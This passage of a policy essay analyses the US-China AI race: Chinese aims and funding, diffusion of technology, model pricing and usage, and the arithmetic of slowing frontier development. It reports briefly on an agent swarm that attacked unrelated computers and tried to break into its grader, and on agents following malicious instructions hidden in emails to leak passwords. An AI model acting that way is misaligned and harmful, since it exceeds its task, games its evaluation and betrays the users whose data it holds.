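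The government's decisions about chips are better evidence than its official plans. If Chinese leaders expected AGI within a few years and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others, they would want as many good chips as possible immediately. Instead, they kept most of the available H200s out of the country to protect Chinese chipmakers. They also have not pooled the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI, and they let companies publish models that American competitors can study. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that the United States would hardly have allowed H200 sales to China if it had consistently been racing.

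Americans may have created the race to superintelligence, but China has still chosen to compete for leadership in AI more broadly. It made that goal clear in its 2017 plan, before most American officials took AGI seriously.

### What Chinese companies want and can afford

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI want to build AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI the company's primary objective, and later that year described it as a step towards superintelligence. These goals closely resemble OpenAI's. Some prominent Chinese scientists have a different idea of AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, argue that it must be able to act in the physical world.

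Some researchers at Chinese companies feel they are in a race. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a widely read blog post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." Zhang explains in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year, but thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Liu especially didn't want Anthropic to control AGI. However, he described a race between companies, and he wanted to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, which is almost the opposite of seeking a monopoly.

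Chinese companies have much smaller budgets than American ones. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. The comparison isn't exact, and it leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and other large Chinese companies, but differences in accounting can't explain a gap of nine to one. State money would not close the gap either. Even if China's new $138 billion venture fund spent everything on AI in one year, it would spend about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to.

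### The fundraising of 2026

DeepSeek's fundraising is the best sign that the Chinese effort at the frontier is growing. The company used to rely on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, quoted Liang as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. Yet *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was raising at least $12 billion, and perhaps $15 billion, with backing from Tencent. Private investors put about that much into all Chinese AI companies combined in 2025.

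DeepSeek's total for the year, roughly $21 billion, is only about half of what OpenAI raised in a single round in March 2025. Much of the other Chinese fundraising that autumn was for applications and chips. Manus, which makes AI agents, raised more than $500 million, and the video generator Kling chose banks for a share sale of over $1 billion. The chipmaker Biren sought about $510 million, and state funds increased their support for Hua Hong, which was expanding production of older types of chip. This pattern fits the view in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that China, unlike the United States, is not focused on AGI alone.

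DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to raise money, because it doesn't have enough compute to serve its customers. The size of the round suggests that Chinese investors now take frontier AI more seriously, but it doesn't show that the government asked them to or that American pressure was the reason.

### What the military wants

The Chinese military's aims are the hardest to judge from public sources. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted a move towards "intelligent warfare". But an army doesn't need AGI to steer drones, analyse satellite images or break into computer networks.

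Fear of American models could still lead China's security agencies to pursue frontier models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chen mentioned the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Agencies that fear such attacks have good reason to want models equally good at hacking, even if economic planners would settle for cheaper, slightly weaker ones.

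### Why China could still be a threat

China's official texts may conceal what it wants. A government secretly planning to build superintelligence first would have good reason to publish modest plans. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, is similarly suspicious of WAICO, the international AI organisation that China has proposed. It argues that China is using the language of cooperation to create a body whose rules it will set.

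But a large secret project would be hard to hide, because it would have to take chips from Chinese companies that are already short of them. A plan to take over a company's models later would be much harder to detect, because it would need almost no chips until the government acted.

Company goals can also become state goals. OpenAI had pursued AGI for years before a commission proposed in 2024 that the American government do the same. DeepSeek or Alibaba could similarly persuade Beijing to pursue AGI, especially if their models began to do much of their own research. So far, DeepSeek's success has mostly encouraged China to put its models into more products.

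China can threaten the American lead without seeking superintelligence. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that who leads may depend on how one defines the competition. Transformer quotes David Sacks defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Chinese companies are clearly trying to prevent that. The Chinese scholar Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that China should use open models and low prices to win business and influence in other countries. The subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao's strategy of winning rural areas first. Chinese models also have customers in America. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

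By Sacks's definition, the two countries are in the same race and China has a real chance of winning. This is a serious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but Sacks's definition also makes being first less urgent, because a country that loses customers can win them back with a better or cheaper product. Believers in the dominance doctrine, by contrast, expect the loser to stay behind for good.

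### How China reacted to the pacing proposal

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow frontier AI and for the United States to tighten its technology restrictions on China. He predicted that the restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years," according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Chinese officials and state media responded within two days, mostly to the call for restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI." A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

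Chinese commentators also questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Liu's argument is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the American industry.

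The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang raised the more practical problem that Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China while also saying that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, told NPR that Beijing would naturally ask what such cooperation would look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute.

The critics didn't dismiss the risks of AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" but also warned that excluding China would make a loss of control over AI more likely. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes sympathetic Chinese coverage of an earlier essay by Amodei, including an article that called him "gentle and elegant." The September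 reaction therefore looks more like an objection to a slowdown that would leave China further behind than to any slowdown at all. But state media choose which experts to quote, so their coverage is a better guide to the official position than to what Chinese researchers think.

### How the race narrative could make itself true

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence now, American behaviour could persuade it to start:

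1. American leaders call AI a race that one country will win, and they restrict China's access to technology.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold China back, and that the most advanced AI must be valuable enough to justify doing so.
3. China invests more in chips and frontier models.
4. Americans see this investment as proof that China is racing, so they tighten the restrictions or speed up their own work.

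The American statements and restrictions are well documented. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how Washington came to both help American companies pursue AGI and slow China down, beginning with the October 2022 export controls. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) includes a recording of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

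There is also plenty of evidence that people in China see these policies as hostile. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* compares them to CoCom, the Western system that kept advanced technology from communist countries during the Cold War. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that three American administrations in a row have treated China as their main rival in AI. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot against China and underestimate how sincerely some Americans believe what they say about AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the AI Action Plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

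However, most of these people conclude that China must protect itself from American pressure, not that it must build superintelligence first. Liu Shengyu's fear of Anthropic controlling AGI comes closer to the second conclusion, but he is one researcher, not a government official. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders have reached that conclusion.

American controls have clearly increased Chinese investment in chips. Chan says that restrictions under the first Trump administration and the Biden administration "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. China had already set ambitious chip targets in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing programme. There is no comparable evidence that the controls caused the new spending on frontier models.

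Chinese progress has caused alarm in the United States. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A former White House adviser under Biden, he said that administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough. The rule on rented compute followed in November 2026, and China promised countermeasures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this pattern of American restrictions and Chinese responses a "snowball effect."

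Such a cycle doesn't have to grow without limit. Suppose that China raises its effort by *a* per cent for every 1% increase in American effort, and the United States raises its own by *b* per cent for every 1% increase in China's. An initial American increase of 1% then grows to

total American increase = 1 / (1 − *ab*) per cent

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is only about 1.33%. The increases add up without limit only if *ab* is 1 or more. American companies barely changed their spending plans after DeepSeek R1, so *b* is probably small for them. Governments have reacted more strongly, but much of their effort has gone into holding the other side back.

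The cycle would become much more dangerous if China's government began to treat superintelligence as a prize that only one country could win. It might then give most of the country's best chips to one or two developers and stop them from publishing their models. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done either.

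## Does inventing AI first matter more than using it widely?

Being first to build a better AI model matters most if a country can turn a few months' lead into an advantage that others can't undo. No country has done that with AI so far. In earlier industrial revolutions, the countries that spread new technology through their economies gained the most, even when others led in inventing it. Cheap, widely used models may therefore affect the rivalry between American and Chinese developers more than the contest for the best model does.

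### No second place?

"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS, adding that there would probably be no second place. Three weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports the remark and suggests that he was addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, places Bessent's remark in the weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Both men had political reasons to raise the stakes. But on the day of his own remark, Trump also signed an accord in which AI companies committed to internal controls and independent audits, so he did not treat the race as a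 reason to drop every safeguard.

Bessent's warning was about China "pulling away", which means a lead that keeps growing. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect recursive self-improvement to cause this. In a simple model, a lead grows in proportion to its size, while copying shrinks it:

lead next year = lead this year × (1 + r − c)

Here r is the rate at which the lead feeds its own growth, and c is the rate at which the follower closes it by copying or by making the same discoveries. Suppose the lead is 7 months and r is 50% a year. In three years, the lead grows to about 12 months if c is 30%, but shrinks to less than 4 if c is 70%. A small lead compounds only if r is greater than c. The Chinese lag has varied since 2023 but has shown no lasting upward trend, so there is no sign of compounding yet. However, most of that record predates the acceleration of 2026.

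A lead could also become permanent without growing, if the leader used it to do something the follower couldn't reverse after catching up. Whether the leader has time to do this depends on how long it takes to turn a model into a usable system. A leader 7 months ahead that can find flaws in an opponent's software within a month has about 6 months in which nobody else can do the same. But a new missile-defence system might take five years to build even with AI's help, and the follower would have an equally good model for more than four of those years.

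Cyberattacks are therefore the most plausible way for a short lead to bring military power. But an opponent can repair its software, disconnect important systems or threaten to retaliate by other means. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects governments to sabotage a rival's AI project if they think it could give that rival permanent dominance. The winner-takes-all claim would be much stronger if AI sped up factories and weapons programmes as much as it speeds up programming, because the leader could then build things before the follower caught up. So far, though, AI has mostly sped up work that people do on computers.

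### Ding's theory of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks technology usually changes the balance of power much more slowly. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on creating "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than on connecting them with ordinary towns such as Iowa City.

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which begin with few uses. Colleges and technical schools then train large numbers of engineers to adapt them to different industries. Firms gradually adopt them, and productivity rises across the economy, often decades after the invention. The country where this happens fastest becomes richer than its rivals and can use that wealth to pay for military power.

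Ding contrasts this with the older "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few important new industries. A simple approximation shows why wide use can matter more:

gain in national productivity ≈ sum of (each industry's share of the economy × its own gain)

If an industry that makes up 3% of the economy doubles its productivity, national productivity rises by about 3%. If a general-purpose technology makes industries that account for 60% of the economy only 10% more productive, the national gain is 6%.

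#### Germany and the United States

In the second industrial revolution, which began around 1870, Germany led the world in chemicals. It had outstanding scientists, and companies such as BASF and Bayer dominated the market for synthetic dyes. By the leading-sector theory, Germany should have become the foremost economic power, but the United States did instead.

Ding attributes the American success largely to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that parts become interchangeable. Gunmakers used them early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted similar methods. American colleges and technical schools trained many mechanical engineers who could take these methods from one industry to another. Even in chemistry, where Germany had made more of the famous discoveries, the United States gained by applying basic processes across many industries.

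The comparison is strong evidence that a country can dominate an important new industry without becoming the leading economic power. It is weaker evidence that the spread of machine tools decided the outcome, because the United States also had more people, land and raw materials, and a large home market, and it suffered far less than Germany in the First World War.

#### What the critics say

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues find much of this history persuasive but question how well it applies elsewhere. David Kang doubts Ding's account of Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but spread computers through its economy less widely than the United States did. He thinks Japan was simply too small to overtake the United States, whereas China has four times the American population. Ding replies that population alone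 is a poor measure of power. Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's in 2025, and Japan was much closer to America in output per person than China is.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory can't identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He also argues that it is of little help to politicians, because the gains may take decades to appear, and that it neglects politics, since wide adoption creates losers who may resist it. Ding accepts that politics needs more study, and points out that the benefits of spreading a technology go to many scattered firms, so no single group has much reason to lobby for it.

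Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important question for AI, which is whether it differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and help to spread itself. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers to install electric motors. If AI agents could install and adapt AI systems, a country would need fewer trained people to spread the technology, and the country with the best agents might also adopt AI fastest. Inventing AI first and using it widely would then be much the same thing. But companies still need people to connect AI to their data and change how staff work.

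### Is China bad at spreading technology?

Ding finds that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he argues that people who count only breakthroughs overlook this weakness. In his book, he cites China's weaker training in software engineering and its firms' lower use of digital technology, and concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI.

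After DeepSeek released R1, for example, a Chinese think tank boasted that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek's models by early March 2025. According to *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, many state bodies did so by buying an "all-in-one machine", a computer with the model already installed. The newsletter translated a report by the Chinese outlet Leiphone, whose journalist asked vendors how many customers had bought again. Only one leading vendor had any repeat sales, of two machines to a research institute. Starting in April, enquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

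Many early buyers wanted to say they used DeepSeek, and paid little attention to the software or whether it was worth the money. Vendors advertised products as ready before they had finished adapting them. Some machines couldn't serve enough people at once in large hospitals, and small hospitals often had outdated computer systems. This evidence comes from one product in one year, and disappointed buyers may have switched to an online service. But it shows that official counts of deployments can greatly overstate how much people use AI.

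### Official targets and actual use

China's AI Plus programme began in August 2025. The official text from the State Council (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. It also encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects.

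These targets are vague. The text counts AI phones, connected cars, home appliances and wearable devices as new smart devices. The USSC, an Australian research centre, notes that the government gives no guidance on measuring penetration. China might therefore reach 70% largely because people replace their old phones. A related plan for manufacturing, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. These could teach other factories what works, but they would be only a tiny fraction of Chinese firms. Qian complains that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions like these for achievements.

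A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, so adoption is still concentrated in the industries closest to the technology. The best-known Chinese figures are for people rather than firms. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier.

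That was 42.8% of China's population. The newsletter concludes that China is behind because an American survey found that 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI, but the Chinese percentage includes small children and the very old. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64. If 85% of the users were in that age group, about 53% of working-age people would have used generative AI, almost the same as in the United States. Estimates also vary greatly with the method used, and Microsoft's for the United States is only 31.3%.

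Other sources also disagree about whether China leads in using AI. The Wire China reports that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but notes that people who run downloaded models are hard to count. Wei Sun, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, thinks China is spreading AI faster than the United States but earning less from it. Personal use was probably similar in the two countries by the end of 2025. There is no good evidence that Chinese firms use AI more deeply than American ones.

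China could do better in factories, where it has about 2 million industrial robots, though many of these use no AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, describes how this could become an advantage. Factories would install cheap open models, collect data from real machines and use it to improve the models. American controls on chips would do little to stop this. The Chinese government also allows companies to record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect it.

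However, this cycle works well only if the data reaches the people who train models. Chinese companies often choose open-weight models to keep their data to themselves, according to Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*. A carmaker could still use its data to improve its own robots, but its competitors and the big AI developers might learn nothing from it.

### How much cheaper are Chinese models?

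AI companies usually charge per million tokens, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. To compare models, Artificial Analysis uses a mix of three parts reading to one part writing:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

Luong reports that two models with the same score of 47 on the company's index had different blended prices in January 2026: $1.20 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026) gives February prices that work out to $0.50 for M2.5, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, and $10 for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

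The price per token can exaggerate the saving, because some models need more tokens to do the same task. GLM-5.3 was still far cheaper per task than a comparable American model, but Kimi K3 was not. DeepSeek also raised prices significantly for its newest flagship models in August. Many Chinese models are cheap, but the saving is clearest among the smaller ones.

### Who uses them?

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection and publishes how many tokens each model processes. The Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) report its autumn figures.

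| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Leading Chinese models | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | 12.1 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 44% | ITC.ua |
| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 50% | Global Times |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 53% | Yicai Global |

The Chinese share averaged only 11% in 2025, so these developers did shift toward Chinese models. But the lead over American models is less certain than the headlines suggest. Global Times attributes only 19 trillion tokens to American models in the October week. Another 66 trillion are unassigned, probably because the national totals include only the most popular models. If American models had processed all of those, the two countries would have been almost level.

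OpenRouter's data are also a poor sample of AI use worldwide. The service attracts developers who like to compare and switch between models, so they probably care more about price than most customers. The data exclude people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also exclude companies that run downloaded Chinese models on their own computers.

A large share of tokens can also bring in a much smaller share of revenue. If Chinese models process 53% of the tokens at a quarter of the American price, they bring in only about 22% of the money. The leading Chinese models in October were mostly small, cheap versions, three of them with "Flash" in their names. Customers don't stay with them for long. MiniMax's M2.5 ranked first in February, but no MiniMax model was in the top five in October. Gul reports that Meituan's LongCat, which was trained entirely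 on Chinese chips, reached the top three within weeks of its release.

#### American firms and poorer countries

Some American companies have moved work to Chinese models. The start-up Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions of dollars. OpenRouter's chief operating officer said that American companies use Chinese open models disproportionately for agents, which carry out long tasks and therefore consume many tokens. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that about 80% of start-ups that build on open models use Chinese ones. If a quarter of all start-ups built on open models, that would mean about a fifth of all start-ups used Chinese ones.

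Price matters even more in poorer countries, where few people can afford an American subscription. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, helped by its free chatbot. AI Plus makes it an official Chinese aim to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities. Luong warns that the United States could lose influence over technical standards as Chinese models spread, even if it keeps the best models. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Programmers who learn on Qwen may keep building with it, although the rapid changes on OpenRouter show how easily developers can switch.

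#### Are they safe to use?

A company that uses DeepSeek's own online service sends its data to a Chinese firm, which must obey Chinese law. Running the published model on an American server avoids that problem, but the model may still be unsafe. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. An attacker could use such an instruction in an email to make the agent send out passwords. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims than American models did.

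Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better. The danger also depends on what the model is used for. A model that sorts product reviews can do little harm, while one that can read a bank's files and send messages needs much stronger safeguards. Banning all Chinese models would rule out both kinds of use and remove some of the cheapest options.

### Does competition speed up adoption most?

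Competition probably speeds up adoption more than it speeds up progress at the frontier, because a cheap model can affect customers within weeks. A developer who pays 75% less per token can use four times as many tokens on the same budget. Tasks that were too expensive to automate become worth automating, and firms that must keep their data private can run a capable model themselves.

But much of the growth in the use of Chinese models comes from existing AI users switching suppliers. Lindy, for example, was already using AI when it cut its costs by moving from Claude to DeepSeek. Total use on OpenRouter grew about 17-fold between February and November, and use of models outside the leading Chinese group also grew greatly. Nobody knows how much of that growth would have occurred at American prices. American companies also didn't cut prices generally in response to Chinese competition, since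 The Decoder reported in July that their prices per token were still rising.

Rivalry with the United States is only one reason Chinese models are cheap. An employee of a Chinese cloud company told Sinocities that developers publish their models because of "involution", a Chinese term for exhausting competition in which everyone works harder for less profit. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, according to Luong. Chinese companies thus seem to cut prices mainly because they compete with one another, which is also the main reason American companies hurry at the frontier. Rivalry with the United States contributes through AI Plus, which aims to make China the leader in using AI, and through the chip shortage, which gives developers another reason to let others run their models.

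Cheap models also do little to remove the obstacles that left buyers of DeepSeek machines disappointed. A hospital with outdated records and no trained staff will struggle with a free model as much as with an expensive one. Competition therefore speeds up adoption most among programmers, start-ups and individuals, and much less in large organisations, where wider use could raise productivity across the economy.

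The supply of new open models could also shrink. At a conference in Shanghai in 2026, the heads of Chinese AI companies said the government had not pressured them to stop publishing models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of the most advanced models. Such limits would slow adoption abroad only gradually, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

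## Could the United States slow AI development without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow its frontier AI developers to half speed for about a year and stay ahead of China, as long as they all slowed down together. A much longer slowdown would preserve the lead only if China slowed too, either by agreement or because it depends on American progress. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and to keep people in charge of military decisions, but not to limit how fast AI improves.

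### Amodei's proposal

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for "pacing", his term for slowing the growth of AI capability. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and AI agents had done dangerous things that nobody asked for. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

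The proposal has three steps, which need not come in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, almost the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

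Companies would still train new models. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore also wants stricter limits on chips, distillation and the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

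The November sequel outlines a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says its main elements include risk assessments before training, independent tests that let the government block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. The most novel element would limit the pace of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

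### How long would a seven-month lead last?

Suppose America is L months ahead, and u and v are the speeds of American and Chinese progress as shares of the normal pace. If China moves faster, it catches up after

time = L / (v − u)

With a 7-month lead, America at half speed and China at full speed, that is 7 / (1 − 0.5), or 14 months.

China might also slow down, because its developers learn from American models and research. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on American progress, China's speed becomes

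v = (1 − d) + d × u

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, China slows to three-quarters speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and the lead lasts 28 months (7 / (0.75 − 0.5)).

| American speed | Lead lasts if China is independent | Lead lasts if half of Chinese progress depends on America |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 months | 140 months |
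| 75% | 28 months | 56 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0% | 7 months | 14 months |

In every row of the middle column, America has given up exactly 7 months of progress by the time China draws level. Amodei's rule therefore sets the same limit on the total delay whether America halts briefly or slows down mildly for longer. If L is America's lead and d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on America, the limit is L / (1 − d). A 7-month lead thus allows a 14-month delay if half of Chinese progress depends on America. To delay critical capabilities by one year without losing that lead, America would need about 42% of Chinese progress to depend on it. For two years, it would need about 71%.

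Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on distillation and foreign compute. Both seem to have saved them a few months, but China also has its own researchers and training methods.

#### What the sum leaves out

A dependent China would not slow down immediately, because its developers could keep learning from American models that are already public. If China stayed at full speed for six months before slowing to three quarters, the American lead would last 22 months instead of 28. The size of the lead is also uncertain. If the United States slowed to half speed and an independent China did not slow down, a 4-month lead would last 8 months and a 9-month lead would last 18.

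Export controls help preserve the American lead by slowing China. If they held China to 80% of its normal pace, a 7-month lead would last about 23 months with the United States at half speed. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can see what has worked. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier far ahead if the United States slowed down.

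A government would probably return to full speed before the lead was gone. If it wanted to keep three months of its lead, perhaps so that companies could repair their software before an opponent had an equally good hacking model, it could slow development to half speed for only 8 months.

Running at half speed would also slow research much more than the waiting period in Amodei's sequel might. If a company finished a model every six months and each one made research 20% faster than the last, a 90-day wait would leave it using the older model half the time, slowing research by about 8%. At that rate, a 7-month lead would last seven years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would slow it by 25%, and the lead would last 28 months. The rule would thus slow research most when AI was accelerating its own development fastest, which is when Amodei most wants people to have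 more time.

### How large a lead would be enough?

After meeting Xi in Washington in September, Trump rejected any slowdown, saying America is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more and gave that as a reason not to share technology with China. But if he is right about the lead, slowing down is safer than Amodei thinks, because an 18-month lead would take China three years to close if the United States went at half speed.

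Qian raises a similar objection. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Policy seems to rest on the assumption that a bigger lead is always better, and when measurements of frontier models look reassuring, people worry about China's engineers, power stations or cheap models instead. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. Some ways of getting further ahead, such as faster recursive self-improvement, would also bring on the danger that pacing is meant to reduce.

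Qian is persuasive about the politics, but a government could set a target for the lead it needs. If it wanted to delay progress by six months in total and keep a three-month reserve, it would need a nine-month lead over a fully independent China, and a smaller lead over a dependent one. Setting the target in advance would make it harder to raise each time the lead grew.

Some safety measures would barely affect America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If safety work used 5% of American compute, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.5 times. Under the usual assumption that lead time scales with the logarithm of the compute advantage, this would set the United States back by 8 to 16 days. This is a good answer to people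 who object to the resources that testing requires. It doesn't apply to rules that make companies wait, since extra chips can't shorten a mandatory delay.

### Too weak, too convenient or too hard to define

Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and says a slowdown is not enough. thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but fears that companies could satisfy its rules without becoming safer, for example by writing their risk reports to suit the auditors. Companies have also given outside evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei objects that a pause would let authoritarian states get ahead, so thezvi wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined.

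Other critics suspect that the proposal serves Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told followers that rules for frontier developers favour established companies with many lawyers, and that Amodei doesn't explain who would control the regulator. The timing, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, added to the suspicion. But Anthropic's main rivals also supported the September proposal, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A rule can benefit all of these companies and still make AI safer, so their motives don't show whether the rule is good.

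The criticism that slowing AI development would help China is fair if the United States alone slows down and does so by more than its lead. Amodei proposes limiting the total delay and tightening export controls to avoid this. But tighter controls make China less likely to cooperate, as Chinese commentators have pointed out.

One practical difficulty is deciding what to slow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier well enough to do this. A law could instead set rules for things that are easier to count, such as compute or days of waiting, but companies would look for ways to make faster progress within those rules.

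In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing now without committing to a slowdown. They take seriously an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the government to help develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They favor measures that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

### Why close rivals take more risk

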